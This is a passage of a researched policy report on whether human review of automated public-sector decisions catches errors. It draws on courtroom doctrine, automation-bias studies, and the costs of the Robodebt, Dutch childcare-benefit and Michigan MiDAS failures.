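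Public registers, such as Canada's published assessments and the US inventories, help outsiders find such gaps. British central government bodies must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. But an agency can list a poor system in a register and keep using it.

Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, comes closer to Green's position. He wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, but the report does not necessarily reflect its views. He calls the human in the loop "unsatisfactory" because human review is not always meaningful, and criticises the lack of clear performance standards for words such as "fair" and "safe".

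Karanicolas wants agencies to audit their pilots honestly, publish their risk assessments and plan how to manage failing systems, so that agencies are willing to retire those systems. He also suggests that agencies could set up bodies where civil society groups share in decisions. This would give outsiders some of the power that Green would give them, but only if the agency let them change its plans.

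### Why banking regulators look beyond the reviewer

Banks face the same problem with far more decisions. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned whether a human in the loop is an adequate control. They suggested that checking individual outputs is not enough and that assigning responsibility for the whole process is more important for firms.

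The spread of AI agents strengthens their argument. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion in which members of the consortium, a forum the Bank runs with industry and outside experts, noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. If an agent takes 40 steps to settle an insurance claim, a person who approves each step becomes the slowest part of the process. A consortium workshop in June treated the human in the loop as one feature of a well-run system, along with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and auditable records of decisions.

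Existing banking rules suit this approach. In its reply to a parliamentary inquiry on AI in finance, the Bank of England cited the model risk principles it issued to banks in 2023. These principles focus on outcomes and apply regardless of the technology a model uses. The Bank said it intended to build on them in 2026.

A bank also has a supervisor that can inspect it, fine it and restrict its business. Few benefits agencies answer to anyone with such powers over their everyday decisions. If a government copied the banks' approach without creating a similar supervisor, it might assign "overall accountability" to someone without a way to enforce it.

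### The Tameside duty to inquire

English courts can provide some outside pressure, because a public authority must take reasonable steps to inform itself before making a decision. The leading case is Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council, reported in 1977. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The education secretary doubted there was enough time, particularly as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

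Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself adequately because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

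Samiul Huq argues that the same duty applies to officials who rely on AI. When AI materially influences a decision, he says, the authority should investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the legal context and on how heavily it relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were.

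Suppose a housing official reads a tenant's file, sees that an AI system has flagged it, and stops the payment. If the agency has never checked how often the flags are wrong, it cannot know how much weight this one deserves, however carefully the official read the file. The duty of oversight belongs to the agency, which cannot meet it merely by having another official sign off.

But courts apply the duty leniently. In the Plantagenet Alliance case (2014), the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. In Balajigari (2019), the Court of Appeal added that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. This would help a tenant whose landlord or agency ignored her hardship.

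Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough for AI. He suggests closer review where a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about the system's reliability.

His approach needs no new legislation, but courts would probably accept some weak evidence under it. An agency might satisfy a court with a supplier's report of good results in another city, even though the report would contain nothing about the agency's own reviewers. Craig's stricter review would be more likely to expose that gap. Under either approach, someone has to know that AI influenced the decision and then bring a case, usually within three months and after the harm has begun.

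### Self-assessment, delay and the wronged tenant

An agency that must prove its own system works has an incentive to make the test easy. The housing agency could choose simple cases or assign its best officials to them. Green's public stage would reveal this only if outsiders could examine the data, so an independent auditor should choose the cases and run the test. For oversight across government, Karanicolas points to FedRAMP, the US program that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. He considers it the most comprehensive model available but is unsure whether it could handle so many kinds of enforcement work.

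Fining an agency is also awkward, because taxpayers pay the fine and the money may come out of the budget for reviewers. Suspending its permission to use the system would be a better penalty, since the agency would lose the savings it hoped for. The supplier may deserve some of the blame too. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and said responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. An agency that takes all the blame for a supplier's faulty update is in much the same position as Elish's operators.

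Delay also costs money. In the earlier cost comparison, AI with full review cost £37 less per claim than officials alone when a wrong decision cost £1,200. On 100,000 claims a year, a six-month approval process would therefore forgo £1.85 million in savings. By contrast, raising the catch rate from 64% to 82% in the housing example prevents 270 wrongful suspensions, worth £324,000 a year. A long review is thus hard to justify for small improvements, but easier to justify where a bad system could harm thousands of people before anyone stopped it. Because suppliers update their models often, agencies could rerun a fixed set of test cases for routine updates and save the full procedure for new uses and major changes.

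The hardest objection is that even a well-tested system makes mistakes about some people. Karanicolas accepts that regulating risk works better against structural harms than individual ones, and the 270 tenants who wrongly lose their money each year gain nothing from a good average. Even a poor reviewer can help some of them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved. When a person reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, Crootof and colleagues report. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Both error rates are so high that the agency could hardly have justified either arrangement in advance.

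A government can make the agency prove its system works and still give every tenant a person to turn to. That person needs enough time to read the tenant's file and the authority to restore the rent money within days. The agency should not count on these corrections to meet its limit on harm, because many tenants will never ask for one. It should still record them. If 30 tenants in a month lose their payments because of the same employer's faulty pay records, the agency can correct the records and look for other affected tenants who have not complained.

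## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Complaints from tenants reveal some of the errors an agency's reviewers missed, but not what share of errors the reviewers catch. Every approach that relies on a reviewer depends on that share. Researchers have studied reviewers in experiments, in Polish job centres and at an American child-welfare hotline, and the results differ widely.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as when an official stops a payment because of a false flag. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when an official approves a fraudulent claim. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

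*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks such as flying or medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears more when the task is to predict what people will do. Government work includes both kinds of task, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

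### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

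In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show it, perhaps because a national scandal over childcare benefits had just made them alert to discrimination. These results don't show how often reviewers catch errors, because someone who believed every algorithm and every expert would treat the two the same.

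*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust. Such officers might well catch an error that surprises them but would probably accept one that confirms a mistaken hunch.

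*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers correct discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked without AI, another got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and a third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

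The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They followed neither closely, choosing an applicant whom the AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed their decisions. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men, so reviewers can distrust a system and still be influenced by its bias. The fair AI removed the gender gap, but participants partly overrode it to suit their own preferences.

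Participants in the experiment earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI. They were not paid to be fair, so officials with a legal duty not to discriminate might do better. The experiment also did not measure how many specific errors participants corrected, so the 55% is not the share of errors they caught. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) nevertheless concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

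People did worse in other studies. Walter's (2023) policy brief on the EU's AI Act cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists were less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer than when they had no AI help.

### People and AI combined

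*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI alone did better than the people alone. When the people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

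Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually outperformed people working without it, but that adding a person tended to lower performance on tasks where the AI alone was better than people alone. An official can therefore gain from a system's advice and still make the system's results worse by reviewing them. As systems improve, AI alone will be better at more government tasks, so human review will tend to lower performance on more of them.

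Their average covers many kinds of task and participant, and most of the systems were weaker than today's. It also measures overall performance, so a loss could come from people accepting wrong answers, rejecting right ones or both. The Joint Research Centre's experiment, which came too late for their review, fits the pattern, since its participants earned no more with AI than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

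### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. About a third were assigned the lowest profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing. Counsellors entered each person's interview answers, and the software calculated a profile, which the counsellors could change.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, though nearly half of them had done so at least once. They had to justify each change in writing, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took no more than four minutes. The software answered eight of the 24 questions from existing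 records, so counsellors in those interviews had an average of at most 15 seconds for each of the other 16. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The low rate of formal changes by counsellors matters because there is reason to doubt the profiles' accuracy. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. It used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. If the algorithm misclassified even 5% of people, counsellors' formal changes could have corrected at most 12% of its errors.

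The official count also misses what counsellors did before the software produced a profile. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. Only some of these workarounds would have helped the client. One counsellor made sure that homeless people ended up in the lowest profile whatever their score, which cut them off from most programmes.

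### A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, based on predictions such as whether a child would be removed from home. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest predicted risk of removal.

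The county later found that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had been working with scores that were sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared how staff had responded to correct and incorrect ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

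In an extension with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that staff appropriately overrode the tool in most cases, and in particular avoided dismissing reports where the score was too low. Staff showed slight automation bias where they needed a supervisor's approval. Racial and socioeconomic disparities in their decisions were much smaller than those the algorithm would have produced alone.

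A "wrong" score in these studies is one that differs from the recalculated score, which is only a prediction. The researchers did not establish which children were in danger, and many of the wrong scores were close to the recalculated ones. The results are still unusually valuable because real staff were handling real cases and did not know anyone would test them.

### Why the two workforces behaved differently

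| | Polish job centres | Allegheny County hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the score | A short interview, which also produced most of the score | The caller's account and hundreds of items of family records |
| Effort needed to disagree | A written justification for every change, open to ministry inspection | A supervisor's approval, only when dismissing the highest-risk cases |
| Source of the errors | Flaws in the data and the formula | Missing data in some live calculations |
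| What researchers measured | How often staff changed any result | Whether staff treated wrong scores differently |

The hotline staff had a better chance of noticing an error than the Polish counsellors did. If a faulty search caused the tool to treat a family as having no history with the county, the screener could see that history in the records. If the formula gave the wrong weight to an answer a counsellor had just typed in, she had no conflicting information that would reveal the mistake.

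The two workforces also had different instructions in practice. The county did not expect its staff to follow the score every time, because the score was one factor among several. Polish counsellors were formally allowed to disagree, but the paperwork and the warning discouraged them.

Part of the contrast may come from a difference in what was measured. The Polish figure counts all changes, including any that made things worse, while the Pennsylvania studies measure whether people reacted to errors. Pennsylvania staff could therefore have responded well to errors even if they overrode few scores. Polish staff might have spotted many errors without recording a change.

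### Rarer errors and faster output

A reviewer who checks 15 cases a day sees three or four errors a week if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, but about one every three months if it is wrong in 0.1%. People who search for rare targets, such as weapons in airport baggage, tend to miss a larger share of them than when the targets are common. The same may well happen with case files, since a reviewer who sees months of correct results learns to regard checking as wasted effort.

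As a system improves, human review can begin to add more errors than it removes, even if reviewers stay equally vigilant. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. On 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, they remove 400 errors and add 95. If a better system makes only 50 errors, the same reviewers remove 40 and add about 100. Review increases the total number of errors when the system makes fewer than about 123, or fewer than nearly 200 if reviewers catch only 50%. An agency might still keep the review if the errors it removes are wrongful evictions and the ones it adds are short delays.

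When a system makes more decisions but review hours stay fixed, officials must spend less time on each decision or review a smaller share of them. Suppose an agency has 15,000 hours of review a year, the work of about nine officials, and its system now makes 300,000 decisions a year, 1,500 of them wrong. The officials could spend three minutes on every decision, or half an hour on each decision in a random 10% sample.

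| | Three minutes on each of 300,000 | Half an hour on each of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed catch rate among cases checked | 20% | 80% |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors removed | 300 | 120 |
| Errors added | 2,985 | 30 |
| Errors left | 4,185 | 1,410 |

With these invented rates, rushed review of everything leaves more errors than no review at all, and almost three times as many as careful review of a sample. The careful reviewers still miss most errors because those errors are outside the sample, so their work is mainly useful for finding patterns that the agency can use to fix the system.

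Most of the field and laboratory evidence concerns scores, grades and recommendations, whereas a language model may produce a page of fluent reasoning. An official who reads a good summary may feel that she has read the evidence itself, a mistake she would not make if she saw only a risk score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent work in which people given fluent help felt that they understood a great deal but learned the least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which a chatbot's suggestions changed what people wrote and what they believed. These results come from writing and learning, so they are only indirect evidence about officials who check claims.

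Agencies may want to use a second AI to check the first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models overseeing work on compliance tasks. Detailed accounts of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make the overseers miss errors. A benefits agency using such an overseer could catch many bad decisions but also block many valid claims.

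### What an override rate hides

An override rate counts both the errors that reviewers corrected and the correct decisions that they changed to wrong ones. Suppose three offices each check 10,000 decisions from a system that makes 500 errors, and each office changes 500 decisions. All three have the same override rate, but one could have corrected every error, another only some, and the third none.

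| Office | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 250 | 250 | 50% | 500 |
| C | 25 | 475 | 5% | 950 |

All three offices report an override rate of 5%. Office A's reviewers made no mistakes, Office B's overrides produced no net improvement, and Office C would have done as well by changing decisions at random. A manager who set a target for overrides could easily turn an office like A into one like C, because officials who ran out of real errors to correct would have to change correct decisions to meet the target.

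To measure the catch rate, an agency also has to check the decisions that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers change 300 of 10,000 decisions, and independent auditors find that 240 of those changes corrected real errors. The auditors then examine a random 970 of the 9,700 accepted decisions and find 16 errors, which suggests about 160 errors among all the accepted decisions. The reviewers therefore caught 240 of roughly 400 errors, or 60%. This estimate rests on only 16 errors in the sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 73%. The auditors should judge each case before they see what the system or the reviewer decided, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

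Planting errors is a cheaper way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The agency inserts cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work and withdraws them before they affect anyone. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% is accurate to within about 11 percentage points, and with 450 it is accurate to within about 4. Ten reviewers would see 450 planted errors in a year if each reviewed roughly one a week along with 75 ordinary cases.

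### Conditions that help reviewers

Having officials decide before they see the system's output has the most direct experimental support, although the results conflict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance, while Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence on such measures as mixed. This approach also takes time, since the official has to do the whole task unaided. An agency could therefore reserve it for the most serious decisions.

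Experiments reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance. This supports giving reviewers more time, but it doesn't establish how many minutes a housing claim needs. More time also helps little if the reviewer has no information beyond the system's output. The hotline staff had independent information, and the minority of judges who improved on the bail algorithm apparently did too. The effect of that information is likely but unmeasured, because neither study varied it while keeping everything else the same.

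According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of a system's output can increase reviewers' over-reliance on it, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an official can check a flag in seconds if it points to the exact line of a payslip. If the explanation is only that the claimant's income pattern is "unusual", she has a reason to believe the flag but no way to test it.

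Experiments found that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions, yet Polish counsellors who feared their supervisors seldom disagreed with the software. This is probably because the counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, so accepting a bad profile was safer. An agency could remove that incentive by auditing accepted and changed decisions equally. It could also drop the extra form for disagreeing, or require a one-sentence explanation for either choice.

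Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. Planted errors can provide that feedback within a day, and they keep errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. Airport security services similarly add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. How much planted errors would improve the review of benefit claims is still unknown.

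### What catch rate an agency can assume

No study described here supports a standard catch rate that agencies could use in planning. The hotline staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases, but they had good information and the errors were ones they could notice. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, the reviewers' changes could have fixed at most about an eighth of those errors.

In Michigan, 93% of fraud accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those made with it. This seems to suggest that reviewers caught most of the errors. If both groups of cases started with the same error rate and reviewers kept every correct accusation, they must have removed about 94% of the wrong ones. But the two groups may not have been comparable.

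An agency whose limit on harm requires reviewers to catch 90% of errors cannot assume that they will. It needs to test this with its own staff, system and caseload. It should report results separately for each kind of error, and for outputs that are too high and too low, because a single average can hide differences between them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistaken recommendations that were too short but discounted those that were too long.

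Even a good local test can go out of date when the reviewers haven't changed. Suppose they catch 90% of typing mistakes but only 20% of errors caused by faulty income records. If typing mistakes make up 90% of the system's errors, reviewers catch 83% of all errors. If an update fixes most of the typing mistakes, so that the two kinds of error become equally common, reviewers catch only 55%.

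## What automated public decisions have saved and what they have cost

An agency that never tests its reviewers may not learn how many errors they missed until an auditor, court or public inquiry investigates years later. The fullest such record concerns Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful type of public inquiry, compared the scheme's promised savings with its results (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

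### Robodebt's missing savings

Benefits in Australia depended on a person's fortnightly income, but the tax office's data covered a longer period. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used a system that divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported. If the two didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

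Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly pay is A$26,000, so the system assumes she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work, and demands that she repay benefits.

Officials had previously used income averaging only occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* describes a 2014 analysis by the Department of Human Services, which found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually. Some of those people may still have owed something, but the department had good evidence before the launch that its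 method was inaccurate. It launched the scheme anyway and stopped reviewing mismatches manually. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* explains that people had to disprove the debts themselves and found it harder to reach a case officer.

| Robodebt, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
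| Net cost | 565 |

The scheme delivered about a twelfth of the forecast savings and cost A$2.39 for every dollar it saved. The department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The scheme was also meant to save officials' time, but its online service failed and the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

The cost of Robodebt grew again in June 2026, when a Federal Court judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The compensation averages A$3,800 per person. An earlier settlement had distributed about A$112 million in 2022, but the claimants' lawyers appealed it in 2024, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class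 action settlement*. The new payments were due before the end of 2026, and the government planned to exempt them from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The 2026 settlement brings the scheme's net cost to about A$1.1 billion. SBS News puts the total at more than A$2.4 billion, which probably includes the debts that the government refunded or cancelled. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at the *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* that the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. The government was never entitled to that money, so A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$2,100 for each person pursued, is a better measure of what taxpayers lost.

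These totals leave out most of the harm to the people affected. Some took out loans or used up their retirement savings to repay debts they did not owe. Two mothers told the commission about their sons, who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme.

### Who answered for Robodebt

The scheme lasted four years despite many warnings. In 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials at Human Services then removed the references to averaging from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in 2015 stated that the government would not change how it assessed income.

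By early 2017, the scheme was clearly unfair and probably illegal, according to the Attorney-General's Department summary. Tribunal rulings corrected some people's debts, but officials did not reconsider the method used to calculate them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in February 2019, officials recalculated it within days and tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November.

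The commission found that Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

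The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review and published rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind savings forecasts and show them to the finance department. The A$4.8 billion forecast would have been hard to defend if officials had attached the 2014 comparison to it.

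### Dutch officials and an all-or-nothing rule

A Dutch case suggests that putting officials back into the process would not be enough to prevent failures like Robodebt. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

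The officials then applied a harsh rule. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs or could not document them, the tax administration could demand back the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Many victims came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, not because the model had selected them.

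Better review of the model's scores would therefore have prevented only part of the harm. An official could correctly find that a parent's paperwork was incomplete and still ruin the family by following the rule. Judges who reviewed the decisions had the information, time and authority to change them, but for years they interpreted the rule the same way.

The Dutch government wanted to recover money lost to fraud but has instead budgeted €11.3 billion over several years for redress, according to the Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget is heading towards €12 billion, that thousands of objections are still open, and that the minister responsible hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

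By the end of 2025, the government had paid parents just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation, an average of about €40,400 each, according to a copy of its answers to parliament on berthub.eu. That works out to about 42,000 parents. The redress effort also includes help with debts and compensation for additional damage, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

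The number of real victims is disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If the seven are right, nearly half of the parents should not have qualified, and the mistaken payments come to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

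The costs may also rise because, in November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in parliament the following week (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, which was more political accountability than followed Robodebt. Later that year, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory data processing. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax administration with a crime.

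### Michigan's review of its fraud findings

Michigan spent about $47 million on MiDAS, the unemployment system mentioned earlier for its high error rates, hoping to process claims more cheaply and find more fraud. The system started running in October 2013. MiDAS made one of the same mistakes as Robodebt when it spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for the first month of a quarter and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden wages in every week of the claim.

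MiDAS sent suspects a questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. Many went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If suspects did not answer, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any official examining the case. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later agreed to review the old ones. In 2017, it finished checking 62,784 findings.

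| How Michigan made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93% for automated findings came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Altogether, the state wrongly found fraud about 44,000 times. On the same assumptions, the full review also lowers the estimated share of wrong findings that officials removed from about 94% to about 86%.

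Michigan refunded about $21 million, and the director of its unemployment agency moved to another job. In 2022, the state's Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency that people could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. Just over 3,000 people shared that money, a small fraction of those wrongly accused.

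### Simple rules and machine learning

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, a division by 26 and a comparison, rather than machine learning. Michigan's wrong findings also came mainly from fixed rules about mismatched wages and unanswered questionnaires. Only the Dutch system used a model that learned from data, and much of the harm there came from a rule that some people wrote and others enforced.

These cases are therefore weak evidence about problems specific to AI, such as models that nobody can explain or that behave differently after an update. They are also weak evidence that AI would repeat the same mistakes. A current language model could read a set of payslips and work out the income for each fortnight, the step that Robodebt skipped, and might do so more accurately than a tired official.

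In Australia and Michigan, agencies that expected an automated system to save money dropped a manual check, made individuals prove their innocence, and kept going after errors appeared. An agency could do the same with an AI system. The formula behind Robodebt, the Australian scheme, was simple enough for anyone to find the flaw with one worked example, yet the scheme ran for four years. An agency could more easily keep a faulty neural network running, because critics would find its errors harder to explain.

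### Automation that grants

Public agencies also automate many decisions with little trouble. In 2022, Canada's immigration department said it could assess routine visitor visa files 87% faster by letting software approve their eligibility. That figure measures speed, not money saved. If the software wrongly classifies a file as not routine, an officer examines it, so the error delays the application but does not cause a refusal.

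In Sweden, agencies automatically decide many cases about parental benefit, individuals' income tax and learner driving permits. The national audit office examined these three uses in 2020. It found that automation had made the work more efficient and the decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to identify cases with a high risk of error or fraud. The systems mostly apply fixed rules to reliable government records, so they are poor evidence about machine learning.

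Errors in these systems often favour the person affected, who seldom complains, so a system can be inaccurate without causing a scandal. A lack of scandal may still be a reasonable sign that the system does limited harm to individuals, since taxpayers as a whole bear the cost of a wrong payment.

### Medicare, British benefits and Canadian tax returns

Some newer systems use AI in decisions that can deny people benefits. In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes for wounds and some knee operations. Medicare had estimated that it spent up to $5.8 billion nationwide in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit, but this is not a forecast of what the trial will save.

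Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to favor refusal in doubtful cases and to hurry the clinicians. Medicare can adjust the payments for quality. Doctors can also resubmit a request or appeal, but these safeguards work only if people use them.

Experience with private insurers in Medicare suggests that few people will appeal refusals. According to the health research organisation KFF, these insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned roughly 82% of those. Fewer than one refusal in ten was reversed on appeal. The refusals that nobody appealed were probably correct more often, but there is no reason to think all of them were. These figures cover decisions made with and without AI, so they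 are not evidence about the WISeR software.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses models to choose which benefit claims its officials should check for fraud or error. In a pilot of one tool, which selected housing benefit claims, about 64% of the flagged claims were wrong, but the share fell to roughly a third once the tool was in regular use. Over three years, officials checked more than 200,000 correct claims at a cost of about £4.4 million, according to records that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024. That is only about £22 a check, so the tool could still have saved money overall. The figure does not include the time and worry of the people who had to prove that their claims were right.

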